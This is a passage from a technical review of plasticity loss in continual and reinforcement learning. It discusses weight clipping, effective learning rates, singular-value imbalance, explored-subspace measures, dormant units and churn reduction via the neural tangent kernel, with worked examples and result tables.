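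*Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (Elsayed, Lan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that limits the weights without pulling them towards any particular value. If a layer's weights are initialised uniformly between $-s$ and $s$, the method resets any weight outside the range $[-\kappa s, \kappa s]$ to the nearest end of the range after every update. With $\kappa = 2$, the algorithm's example setting, a layer's norm can grow to at most about 3.5 times its typical initial value, since the root mean square of the initial weights is $s/\sqrt{3}$.

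Elsayed and colleagues tested weight clipping on streams of a million images that the network saw one at a time, with 20 runs per method. In one stream, the pixels were reshuffled every 5,000 images. Ordinary gradient descent and Adam got worse over the 200 tasks, while clipping and nearly all the other methods designed to preserve plasticity maintained their performance. In two other streams, only the labels were reshuffled, so a network could keep reusing the features it had learned. Clipping was the only method whose accuracy kept improving on these streams. They think this is because methods that pull weights towards zero or towards their initial values also undo useful learning.

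Elsayed and colleagues also trained PPO for 30 million steps on four simulated bodies, with 30 runs per setting. Ordinary PPO improved and then declined, while PPO with weight clipping kept improving. They showed only the bodies on which ordinary PPO declined, so the results give little evidence about how much clipping harms performance when ordinary PPO does not decline. Clipping lowered the weight norm, the share of saturated units and the change in the policy at each update, and any of these could account for the benefit.

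Normalize-and-Project, from Lyle and colleagues' 2024 paper, is a more direct test of the effective learning rate. It puts layer normalisation before every activation function and regularly rescales each layer's weights to their initial norm, so the designer sets the effective rate. The researchers trained a Rainbow agent on ten Atari games for 20 million frames each, then repeated the sequence. On the second visit, the agent with Normalize-and-Project learned about as well as a fresh network, whereas ordinary Rainbow did poorly on every game. They restarted the optimiser and its learning-rate schedule at each switch, which requires knowing when the task changes, and an agent would not always have that information.

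The same paper reports that decay in the effective rate is not always harmful. When the researchers kept the weights from growing, and so held the effective rate constant, many agents learning a single Atari game did worse than agents whose weights could grow, and in some games they made no progress. Lowering the learning rate steadily from 0.0000625 to 0.000001 closed the gap. Across 57 games with four runs each, agents with this schedule and no weight growth beat ordinary Rainbow, Rainbow with layer normalisation and the version with a constant rate. Weight growth had been lowering the effective rate, and the agents needed that decay. A falling effective rate can therefore help within a task and harm learning at the next switch, and a norm curve alone does not show which effect is occurring.

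### Raising the effective rate again

If a network learns more slowly because its effective learning rate has fallen, raising the learning rate should restore its speed. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, tested this by holding the weight norm fixed and periodically increasing the learning rate, which they call re-warming. They trained image classifiers for 70 passes through 10%, 50% or 100% of a dataset, then for another 70 passes through all of it. With a fixed norm and re-warming, starting on part of the data no longer lowered final test accuracy, as it usually does. When the norm could grow, the same learning-rate schedule changed the network's internal features much less in the second phase. This experiment concerns generalisation to new images, not the ability to fit the training data, so it is only indirect evidence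 about trainability.

The results in reinforcement learning were mixed. When Rainbow agents made one update for every four steps of play, the effect varied between games, and several cycles of re-warming the learning rate ended at about the same score as one gradual decay. But the agents recovered faster from re-warming than from resets. With more updates per step, repeatedly raising and lowering the rate helped DQN much more but made it unstable in some games, including Seaquest. Stopping the cycles after 40 million frames and keeping the rate low afterwards greatly improved both agents. Each agent learned only one game, so the experiments show that temporary increases in the rate can help, but not that they would restore learning after a long sequence of tasks.

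### Equal norms, unequal networks

A network can be hard to train even when its weight norm is held fixed. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, so a weight matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has almost the same norm as one with 1.414 and 0.01. When the gradient passes back through the second matrix, the part along its weak direction shrinks a hundredfold, so earlier layers receive almost no signal from that part.

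In *SingularClip*, Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026) argue that this imbalance causes plasticity loss in its own right. Their main measure is the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest. In a network trained on random labels, it grew roughly exponentially in every layer except the last. To isolate its effect, they initialized digit classifiers with $d$ equal singular values per layer and the rest close to zero, and rescaled all the weight matrices to the same norm. Networks with smaller $d$ needed more steps to fit the training data. They also prove that, for a two-layer network without activation functions and with its norms held fixed, the time needed to learn a task that depends entirely on the weakest directions grows at least logarithmically with the condition number. This lower bound grows slowly, and real networks could slow down more.

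Their remedy periodically computes the singular values of each weight matrix and clips them to the range from $1/c$ to $c$. On five sequences of image tasks, with 30 runs each, networks trained this way learned better than those trained with Normalize-and-Project or five other methods. In reinforcement learning, the benefit depended on how heavily the agent reused its data. With one update per environment step, a SAC agent with layer normalisation beat both this method and periodic resets, apparently because there was little plasticity loss to repair. With four or eight updates per step, both interventions did much better relative to that agent.

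*Load Balancing Neurons* (November 2026) also found that weight magnitude is a weak guide to which methods work. It used a long sequence of tasks in which a network must tell two kinds of photograph apart. On this benchmark, accuracy under ordinary training had earlier fallen from 89% to 77% by the 2,000th task. Weight magnitude differed between the study's two network designs but did not separate the methods for preserving plasticity, whereas effective rank put those methods in order.

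### Large weights without lost plasticity

An October 2026 study by Nisioti and colleagues poses the most serious challenge to weight growth as a sign of lost plasticity. They trained policies with PPO and with a genetic algorithm, which takes no gradient steps. In their classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole, the algorithm kept an archive of 256 networks. In each generation, it copied networks picked at random from the archive, added random noise to every weight of the copies, ran all the networks on the task, and kept the best 256. Each run had 20 tasks of 200 generations. The researchers measured the average of the networks in the archive.

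The root mean square of the genetic algorithm's weights grew by one to two orders of magnitude in every classic control setting and in Kinetix, a set of physics puzzles that the agent sees as images. The genetic algorithm still had the highest learning accuracy of any method in 10 of the 18 settings. PPO's weights stayed close to their initial scale, but PPO lost plasticity in most environments. Large weights were therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the loss of plasticity.

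Nisioti and colleagues explain the growth as a random walk. In a network of ReLU units, scaling up a layer generally leaves the preferred action the same, so larger weights don't affect a network's chance of being selected. A rough calculation supports this explanation. The noise added to each weight had a standard deviation of 0.5, and 4,000 independent additions of that size would typically move a weight by about $0.5 \times \sqrt{4000} \approx 32$. This is an upper estimate, because many networks survive for several generations without a new mutation. On HalfCheetah, where the weights did not grow, the standard deviation was only 0.01 and each run had 320 generations, which gives a drift of about 0.2.

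The effective learning rate has a counterpart in the genetic algorithm, even though the algorithm has no learning rate. Its mutations have a fixed size, like Adam's steps, so they too become smaller relative to the weights as the weights grow. This probably does little harm because the mutations start out large. Noise of 0.5 changes a weight of 30 by nearly 2%, whereas one Adam step at PPO's learning rate of 0.0003 on the pole-balancing task changes a weight of 0.3 by about 0.1%. PPO makes up for its small steps by taking 480,000 of them per task. The genetic algorithm has only 200 generations, but each one tests 256 mutated networks and needs only a few to succeed.

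The difference in how PPO and the genetic algorithm find improvements matters more. With very large weights, the softmax that turns a policy's outputs into action probabilities saturates, and the policy gradient almost vanishes. A random mutation can still change which action is most probable, and selection acts on the result without a gradient. Large weights can therefore severely impair PPO without harming the genetic algorithm. The study rules out the idea that large weights make a network unable to learn by any method. It does not contradict the claim that they slow gradient descent in normalised layers, since that claim follows from the algebra and the study's policy networks had no normalisation layers.

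PPO lost plasticity while its weights were at a normal scale, which is harder to reconcile with weight growth as a general explanation. However, Nisioti and colleagues measured only the policy network, and PPO's value network, which is nearly 90 times larger on the pole-balancing task, may have behaved differently. They also describe their measure as weight drift, but the root mean square measures the size of the weights, not their distance from the starting point, so PPO's weights could have moved a long way without growing. Drift does not look like the whole problem either, because an optimiser that pulls weights back towards their initial values, the method of *Fast TRAC*, beat ordinary PPO on learning accuracy in only 8 of the 18 settings.

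A direct test would be to train the genetic algorithm's large-weight networks with PPO and see whether they can still learn. Experiments that start agents with inflated weights, covered later, come closest to this.

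## The subspace that training explores

Researchers can measure how many independent directions the weights have moved in, as well as the size of the weights and their distance from initialisation. A network with a million parameters could in principle move in a million independent directions, but most of its movement during training usually lies in far fewer. If that number shrinks from task to task, the network may be becoming less able to reach the weights that a new task requires.

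The explored subspace dimension has no agreed definition. The name is a description rather than an established term, and papers that measure something similar use other names and formulas. *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026) notes that researchers apply largely the same formulas to weight matrices, activations and the curvature of the loss. Two measures with similar names describe activations. The "effective dimensionality" in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) counts directions in a network's hidden activations on 12 test inputs. *The Stable Recovery Manifold* (2026) reports a "recovery subspace dimensionality" of about 8 for an image classifier with 512 units in its penultimate layer. Both are closer to effective rank than to a count of directions in parameter space.

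### From checkpoints to a number

The common recipe starts with copies of the network saved at $T$ points during training. The evaluator writes each copy as one long list of its $P$ parameters, subtracts the starting weights $\theta_0$, and stacks the differences as the rows of a matrix:

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} \theta_1 - \theta_0 \\ \vdots \\ \theta_T - \theta_0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squared singular values of $D$ show how much of the movement lies along each direction. Dividing each by their sum gives shares, usually called variance shares:

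$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Two formulas are common for turning the shares into one number. The threshold count is the smallest number of directions whose shares add up to 95%. The participation ratio needs no threshold:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

If $k$ directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the participation ratio is $k$.

Suppose the shares are 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The first two add up to 0.95, so the threshold count is 2 at a 95% threshold, and it would be 4 at 99%. The participation ratio is $1/(0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0009 + 0.0004)$, or about 1.23.

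The matrix $D$ can have billions of columns, but the evaluator can compute its squared singular values as the eigenvalues of $DD^\top$, which has only $T$ rows and $T$ columns. The main resource needed is storage for the checkpoints.

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) uses almost exactly this recipe, with at most 100 checkpoints per run. Xu does not centre the data by subtracting the average row, because doing so suppresses the main direction in which the weights drift.

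In *The Ladder in Chaos*, Tang, Zhang and Hao (2023) use the closest version in reinforcement learning, which they call temporal singular value decomposition. They apply it to the policy networks of agents that learn to control simulated bodies. They compute each direction's share from the singular values rather than their squares. In the example above, those shares are about 0.64, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.10, so reaching 95% takes all four directions instead of two.

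They also stack the raw weights without subtracting the starting weights, which can matter more. If the starting weights have a norm of 100 and the policy never moves more than 5 away from them, a single direction, which mostly reflects the starting weights, accounts for over 99% of the sum of squares whatever path the policy took.

### Random walks also look low-dimensional

A low count is easy to over-interpret. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a point that takes independent random steps in a space with far more dimensions than steps. Each step goes in an essentially new direction, so a walk of 1,000 steps explores about 1,000 directions. Yet they proved that, for a long walk with centred data, the variance share of the $k$-th strongest direction is

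$$p_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The strongest direction accounts for about 61% of the variance, and 12 directions account for 95%, because a random walk's slow, long-distance movements dominate its variance. If the evaluator subtracts the starting point but does not centre, as in the recipe above, a similar calculation gives the $k$th direction a share of $8/(\pi^2(2k-1)^2)$, which concentrates the variance in even fewer directions.

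| Analysis of a long random walk | Share of the strongest direction | Directions needed for 95% | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | 61% | 12 | 2.5 |
| Start subtracted, not centred | 81% | 5 | 1.5 |

A count of five therefore does not show that training has selected five useful directions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed a linear image classifier and ResNet-50, a large image network, during training, and found that the variance shares resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift.

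Their result also affects how to read a pattern that surprised Tang, Zhang and Hao. The policies they studied moved almost steadily along one main direction and oscillated along the others, faster along the weaker ones. A random walk produces the same kind of oscillation, with its position along the $k$-th direction following $\cos(\pi k t/n)$, where $t$ is the current step and $n$ the total number of steps. Tang, Zhang and Hao's training method provides better evidence that the major directions matter. It periodically cancels movement along the minor directions and extends movement along the major ones, and it improved the performance of two standard algorithms, TD3 and RAD.

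Tang, Zhang and Hao also found that the movement became more concentrated later in training, which they attribute to slower policy improvement. A path can therefore narrow because an agent has nearly finished learning its task, so narrowing alone is not a reliable sign of lost trainability.

The count also depends on how the evaluator samples the run. It cannot exceed the number of checkpoints per task, and it can rise just because training continued for longer. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied a random walk with a pull towards a fixed point, which resembles training with a penalty on large weights. The walk first behaves like a free one, but once it is far enough out for the pull to balance the random steps, it wanders at a roughly constant distance from that point and its variance spreads over more directions. Comparisons between tasks need the same number of checkpoints at the same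 spacing, and a simulated random walk sampled in the same way is a useful baseline.

### Regions that gradient descent cannot leave

The main theoretical reason to link explored directions to trainability comes from Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*. They argue that networks lose plasticity when training carries the weights into a region that gradient descent cannot leave. They define such a region $\mathcal{M}$ by the condition

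$$\nabla L(\theta) \in T_\theta\mathcal{M} \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ in } \mathcal{M}$$

Here $T_\theta\mathcal{M}$ is the set of directions that run along the region at the point $\theta$. Since the gradient never points out of the region, a network that follows it stays inside. This holds for steps of any size if the region is flat, but if it is curved, a large step can leave it. The authors focus mainly on regions where the condition holds for any data, because then a new task cannot move the network out.

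They prove that two common defects create such traps. One is a frozen unit, whose activation function is flat for every input, so its incoming weights stop changing.

The other defect is a group of cloned units. Suppose two hidden units have the same incoming weights $a$ and the same outgoing weight $c$. For an input $x$, both output $h = f(a \cdot x)$. If $e$ is the error signal at the network's output, the gradients are

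$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = e\,c\,f'(a\cdot x)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = e\,h$$

Cloned units receive the same gradients, so each step changes them in the same way and they remain copies. If a layer of four units, each with three inputs and one output, consists of two pairs of clones, gradient descent can move its 16 weights in only 8 directions. Joudaki and colleagues also prove a more general version, in which the weights within a group of units can differ as long as certain sums of them match. Momentum and Adam do not remove this restriction if the optimiser starts afresh when the units become clones, but weight decay can break some of the symmetries.

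To test the theory, Joudaki and colleagues trained a network, built a wider one from cloned units with matching activations, and continued training both. With ordinary gradient descent or Adam, the wider network stayed in the trap. It escaped when they added random noise to the gradient. In fully connected networks, a single noisy step started the escape, even with noise only 1% as large as the gradient. Dropout also worked, since it switches off different clones at different times. Vision transformers escaped too, but did not move far from the trap. Normalisation layers alone did not separate perfect clones.

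They also trained four kinds of image classifier on sequences of 40 tasks. Where accuracy declined, the share of inactive or duplicate units rose and the effective rank of the activations fell. In a separate regression task whose target kept changing, they trained with gradient descent on 2.5 million examples and then switched to continual backpropagation, a method that keeps adding randomness to the network. The error, which had been rising, began to fall after the switch. This suggests the damage was reversible, but it does not show that the network had been in an exact trap.

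Joudaki and colleagues suggest that ordinary training pushes networks towards these traps, because the low-rank features that help a network generalise on a fixed dataset also tend to come with duplicate units.

The theory is exact only for units that are perfectly frozen or cloned. In practice, networks are more likely to have near-copies, which gradient descent can separate, though perhaps very slowly. Joudaki and colleagues leave open how stable the traps are, and whether a network that has escaped can explore as well as a newly initialized one.

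The theory also concerns the directions in which a network's weights can move, while the recipe counts the directions in which they have moved. If half of a network's million weights froze, the rest could still move in 500,000 directions, and the explored subspace dimension computed from 100 checkpoints might not change.

### Gradients concentrated in a few directions

Other research looks at the direction of individual gradients instead of the path of the weights. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, studied image classifiers using the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. Its eigenvectors are independent directions in parameter space, and its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along them. Early in training, the gradient came to lie mostly in the subspace spanned by the few directions of sharpest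 curvature, about as many as there were classes. This subspace then changed little over long periods.

*Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) tested whether the same is true in reinforcement learning, where the data keep changing as the agent learns. The researchers trained PPO and SAC on twelve simulated control tasks and found the 100 sharpest directions at regular checkpoints. They then computed the fraction of the gradient $g$ inside that subspace:

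$$S_{\text{frac}} = \frac{\lVert P g \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

Here $P$ projects a vector onto the subspace. If the gradient is (3, 1, 1) and the subspace contains only the first coordinate, the fraction is 9/11, or about 0.82.

The PPO networks had about 5,000 parameters each, so a random subspace of 100 directions would contain about 2% of the gradient on average. For SAC's larger networks, it would contain about 0.1%. The measured fractions were far higher, and higher for the value networks than for the policy networks. The subspaces also changed slowly: the one found after 100,000 steps overlapped considerably with the one found after 500,000, although the overlap shrank over time. Each agent learned only one task, so these experiments do not show whether the subspace persists when the task changes.

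Learning also does not necessarily happen in the directions where the gradient is concentrated. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) trained image classifiers normally and then restricted the steps. Keeping only the part of each step in the sharpest directions, which contained much of the gradient, stopped the loss from falling. When that part was removed instead, the loss fell just as it did in normal training, although training this way from the start was often unstable at larger learning rates.

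The choice of directions available to training can matter more than their number. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) restricted a network's training to a chosen subspace. Training was effective with about 300 well-chosen directions, but required about 4,000 when the directions were poorly chosen.

*Label-free steering* (2026) offers evidence more directly related to trainability. It trained a language model by reinforcement learning, changing only the 3,584 bias parameters (offsets) of one layer at a time, and compared nine layers. Before training, it computed the squared length of the gradient within each layer's biases. Ranking the layers by this number closely matched ranking them by accuracy after training, with a rank correlation of 0.917, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Nine layers is a small sample, but all the subspaces were the same size,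 so counting dimensions would not have distinguished them. Unlike the explored subspace dimension, which depends only on past movement, this measure uses gradients from the task the model is about to learn.

### Updates in large pretrained models

For large models, researchers more often examine the total change in each weight matrix, $\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$. The rank of $\Delta W$ is a different quantity from the dimension of the subspace that training explores, because the change between two checkpoints is a single direction in parameter space even if every $\Delta W$ has full rank.

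Reinforcement learning seems to change language models in a particularly simple way. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the strongest singular component of each matrix's change, rescaled it to the size of the full change, and added it to the original model. On average, the resulting model had about 99% of the fully trained model's reasoning accuracy. This figure slightly overstates the effect, because the original model already had some of that accuracy. Still, the same procedure did not work for supervised fine-tuning, which needed many more components and changed the weights by ten to a hundred times as much. Cai and colleagues also found that the strongest component changed almost linearly over training, so they could predict the final update from early checkpoints. This made training up to 2.5 times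 faster while keeping over 96% of the performance.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, offer a partial explanation for low-rank updates. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. It samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Every word in an answer gets the same credit, and the credits within a group add up to zero. Mishra and colleagues measured how many directions the contributions of the different answers covered, using

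$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

This is the participation ratio applied to plain singular values. In the example with variance shares of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, it gives about 2.2 instead of 1.23. Mishra and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics problems with groups of 2, 4 and 8 answers, and got about 2 in every case. That was the highest possible value for groups of two, but the maximum for groups of eight was 7, so the low value is more informative there. These low ranks appeared during normal training, so they do not indicate a failing network.

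Hu and colleagues also trained their robot models with GRPO. They examined $\Delta W$ for three ways of training the same model on the spatial suite: the rank-32 LoRA adapters used in their main experiments, rank-512 adapters, and full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. They computed an effective rank for each layer's change and compared it with forgetting, measured in percentage points.

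| Method | Mean effective rank per layer | Standard deviation across layers | Size of the change (nuclear norm) | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 27.5 | 5.7 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 303.4 | 89.3 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 324.7 | 465.0 | 4.31 | 40.9 |

The rank-512 adapters and full fine-tuning had similar mean ranks, but full fine-tuning led to far more forgetting, so mean rank does not explain the difference. Hu and colleagues point to the variation between layers, since full fine-tuning made extremely high-rank changes to some of them. They suggest that these changes overwrote the model's earlier skills.

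The size of the weight changes could also explain the result. Full fine-tuning changed the weights about ten times as much as the rank-512 adapters did, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of uneven ranks from that of larger changes. With only three methods, many other differences could also account for the result. The paper does not give its formula for effective rank, so its values are hard to compare with those in other studies.

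These results concern forgetting, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether models with higher-rank changes learned later tasks more slowly. The full fine-tuning run did have some trouble learning. Its scores imply that success just after training on each task averaged about 40%, compared with 56.9% before any reinforcement learning. But unstable updates could explain this as easily as a loss of trainability could.

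Adapters also limit these measurements by design, since a rank-32 adapter cannot change a weight matrix by more than rank 32. The reading of 27.5 therefore mostly reflects the chosen rank. A low value for such a model does not mean its weights can no longer change in other directions, because removing the rank limit would make those directions available again.

### Successful training along few directions

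Successful learning can follow a narrow path even in unrestricted networks. Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, trained small transformers on three kinds of arithmetic at once. These networks show grokking: they memorise the training examples first and only much later learn to solve new ones. The networks eventually solved the tasks under all 15 combinations of network size and weight decay.

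Xu then rebuilt each final network from only the strongest directions of its movement during training. Between 2 and 6 directions recovered at least 95% of the original accuracy on all three tasks, even for the largest network, which had 2.2 million parameters. This test is more informative than a variance count because it checks whether the directions matter for performance. However, recovering 99% took more than 30 directions in two of the largest network's five settings, so some weak directions mattered too.

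A training run that looks very simple as a path can still look very complex in its individual weight matrices. It took about half of each matrix's possible directions to account for 90% of the squared change in its weights. When Xu kept only the 50 strongest directions of each matrix, about 88% of the squared change remained, but accuracy was close to chance.

In Xu's study of multi-task grokking, networks trained on three tasks without weight decay memorised the training data but never learned to solve new examples. The strongest direction accounted for 70–80% of the movement in their attention weights, compared with 50–55% in networks that succeeded. This share also tended to be smaller when networks learned more tasks at once. Even in the failed networks, the movement was no more concentrated than a random walk, for which the same uncentred analysis would give 81%.

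## Inactive units, tangent kernel and curvature

Some measures describe how a saved network would respond to its next gradient steps, whereas the path of the weights describes past training. These measures count the units that still respond to the input, the outputs that the network can adjust separately, and the directions in which its loss has curvature.

### Dormant units

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each unit by comparing it with the rest of its layer. In a layer of $H$ units, the score of unit $i$ is

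$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_k(x)|}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the unit's activation on input $x$, and the averages run over a batch of inputs. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold $\tau$, and the usual measure is the percentage of dormant units.

Suppose four units have average absolute activations of 2.0, 1.95, 0.05 and 0. The layer's average is 1, so each unit's score equals its average absolute activation. One unit is dormant at $\tau = 0.025$, and two are dormant at $\tau = 0.1$. Sokar and colleagues used $\tau = 0$ for most of their measurements and 0.1 for most tests of their remedy, so readers need to know the threshold before comparing percentages.

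Because the score is relative to the layer's average, it does not detect a layer whose activations all shrink in proportion. It can also label units dormant when their own activations have not changed. If one unit in a layer of 100 has an average activation of 1,000 and the others average 1, the layer's average is about 11, so the other 99 units score about 0.09 and count as dormant at $\tau = 0.1$.

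Silent units are a concern because they can stop learning. When a ReLU unit's weighted sum is negative, its output and slope are both zero, so the gradients for its incoming and outgoing weights are also zero. If this happens on every input, gradient descent cannot update those weights, and the unit becomes active again only if the inputs or the earlier layers change enough to make the weighted sum positive.

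Sokar and colleagues found that the percentage of dormant units rose steadily while DQN agents learned Atari games. They traced the rise mainly to moving targets. In image classifiers with fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell during training, but it jumped each time the researchers reshuffled the labels. The number also rose in DQN agents trained on a fixed set of recorded play, but fell when those agents trained on fixed random targets. Units that went dormant mostly stayed dormant, and removing them during training did not affect the agent's performance. Dormancy therefore has little immediate effect on performance, and any harm should appear when the agent has to learn something new.

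Sokar and colleagues tested whether dormant units impair learning by taking a DQN agent with many of them and training it to reproduce the outputs of a better agent. Its performance got worse as training went on, while a fresh network given the same training kept improving. But the DQN agent had previously made four times as many gradient updates per environment step as is standard, and such heavy updating also lowers the rank of the activations, so dormant units may have caused only part of the damage.

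Their remedy, ReDo, periodically gives dormant units new incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, which barely changes the network's output. Across 17 Atari games, it prevented DQN's scores from collapsing when the number of updates per step increased. In three simulated robot-arm tasks, however, *DrM* (2023) reports much better results than from resetting only dormant units. Its method also resets other units and uses the percentage of dormant units to decide how much the agent explores. The paper suggests that resetting active units may have helped exploration.

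The link between activation and gradient is specific to ReLU. When the weighted sum of a tanh unit's inputs is 5, the unit outputs almost exactly 1 and gets a high score, but its slope is only 0.0002, so it can hardly learn. When the sum is 0.01, the unit outputs 0.01 and may count as dormant, although its slope is almost 1, the maximum. Leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero, rarely become inactive.

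*Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* tested networks with four activation functions on 1,280 digit images with repeatedly reshuffled labels. Networks with ReLU and leaky ReLU lost trainability, while those with tanh or no activation function did not. Dormancy, update size, activation rank and weight norm all failed to match this pattern. Sokar and colleagues found that dormant units still accumulated, though somewhat less, when they replaced ReLU with another function. Some researchers now score units by the size of their gradients instead. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses one such score, GraMa, as its main indicator of plasticity.

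Measuring dormancy takes one forward pass, but the result depends on the inputs. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, counted dead units, those that output zero on every input, in an image classifier that began with 5 classes and gained 5 more with each task. The count fell over the sequence, partly because the test images became more varied, so each unit was more likely to meet an image that activated it. They used a network reinitialised at every task as a reference. A fixed probe batch would have removed the effect of the changing test images.

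### The empirical neural tangent kernel

Two active units may still respond to the same things, and a network full of such units cannot adjust its outputs independently. The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) measures this for the whole network. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the network's output on input $x$ with respect to all its weights. Each entry of the matrix is the dot product of two such gradients:

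$$N_{ij} = g(x_i) \cdot g(x_j)$$

The simplest case is a network with two weights and no hidden layer, $f(x) = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, in which the gradient is the input itself. For inputs $A = (2, 1)$ and $B = (1, 2)$, the kernel is

$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the output on $A$ is 1 too low, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1. One gradient step on $A$ alone raises the output on $A$ by $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. It also raises the output on $B$ by $0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$, although $B$ was not in the batch. Researchers call this side effect churn.

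Now replace $B$ with $(2, 1.1)$, which is almost the same as $A$:

$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 5.1 \\ 5.1 & 5.21 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of this kernel are about 10.2 and 0.004, so its effective rank is close to 1. The same step on $A$ now raises the output on $B$ by 0.51. If a new task requires raising the output on $A$ and lowering the output on $B$ by the same amount, about two thirds of the error remains after 1,000 steps of training on both inputs.

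In a deep network the gradients depend on the weights, so the tangent kernel changes during training. Each layer adds a term to the kernel, and inactive units contribute nothing to it. The output layer's term is $\Phi\Phi^\top$, the matrix that governed learning speed in the discussion of activation rank. Because the earlier layers add their own terms, a network with low-rank activations can still have a kernel of higher rank.

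Low rank and churn often occur together, but they are different. For example, a kernel with rows $(5, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$ has rank 1 but no churn, because the network cannot change its output on the second input. A diagonal kernel with positive diagonal entries has full rank, but what the network learns on one input does not help with any other.

### Churn in continual reinforcement learning

Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, link the kernel's rank to churn and to lost plasticity. To first order, a training step changes the output on an input $\bar x$ outside the batch by

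$$C(\bar x) \approx -\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[N(\bar x, x)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x)}\right]$$

where $x$ ranges over the training batch. They argue that gradient descent prefers simple functions, so fitting an early task makes the gradients of different inputs more alike. The kernel loses rank, and the next task starts with a network in which each step disturbs more of the other outputs. Learning becomes less stable, which lowers the rank further. This is a reasoned account of the training dynamics, not a proof that the rank must fall.

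Their method, C-CHAIN, draws a second batch alongside each training batch and adds a penalty on the squared churn there:

$$L_{\text{churn}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\left[C(\bar x)^2\right]$$

The penalty pushes the off-diagonal entries of the kernel towards zero and also changes the size of the ordinary update. With PPO, Tang and colleagues apply it only to the policy network. Both batches come from the agent's latest experience, so the method doesn't need stored old data or a signal that the task has changed.

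The C-CHAIN experiments covered 24 continual settings. These included four classic control problems, each turned into a sequence of five or ten tasks by adding a different fixed offset to the observations for each task. They also included 16 ProcGen video games, with five levels per game and 2 million steps per level. The score was the average return over the whole sequence, including the early part of each task, so both fast learning and good final performance raise it. The table gives the sum of the scores within each group, averaged over six runs.

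| Method added to PPO | Four control problems | Sixteen ProcGen games |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1,157.0 | 55.0 |
| Fresh network at every switch | −147.3 | 70.8 |
| ReDo | Not reported | 61.2 |
| Weight clipping | −291.0 | 57.1 |
| Pull towards initial weights | −244.0 | 73.0 |
| TRAC optimiser | −407.3 | 77.3 |
| C-CHAIN | −221.2 | 101.8 |

Ordinary PPO did much worse than fresh networks in both groups. C-CHAIN had the best score in 14 of the 16 ProcGen games, though in several of them its lead was within the margin of error. It also had the highest total on the four control problems, but this somewhat overstates its advantage. Its lead came from one problem, driving a car up a hill, while weight clipping or pulling weights towards their initial values did best on the other three. The total also adds raw returns, which gives more influence to problems with large scores.

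On ProcGen, C-CHAIN beat the agent that got a fresh network at every task switch. Tang and colleagues explain this partly by loss of plasticity within a single task, which a reset at the start does not prevent. An agent that keeps its weights can also reuse skills from earlier levels, so the comparison with fresh networks does not isolate trainability.

The experiments also included three sequences of simulated walking tasks, with 12 runs each. On the two-legged body, ordinary PPO scored 305, compared with 396 for fresh networks and 473 for C-CHAIN. On the four-legged body, ordinary PPO scored 250 and fresh networks 235, a difference well within the error, so there was no sign of lost plasticity. C-CHAIN still scored 315. C-CHAIN also raised the score of a DQN variant from 22.0 to 29.5 in the remaining setting, a sequence of three simplified Atari games.

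The direct evidence about the kernel is much narrower, because Tang and colleagues plotted its rank for only one game, the shooter Starpilot. At each iteration they split the agent's latest experience into 100 batches, computed the gradient of PPO's policy loss on each, and took the threshold rank of the resulting 100-by-100 kernel matrix. Under ordinary PPO the rank fluctuated and fell overall, while the off-diagonal entries grew sharply. With C-CHAIN the rank stayed high and the off-diagonal entries stayed small, and the results for TRAC were in between.

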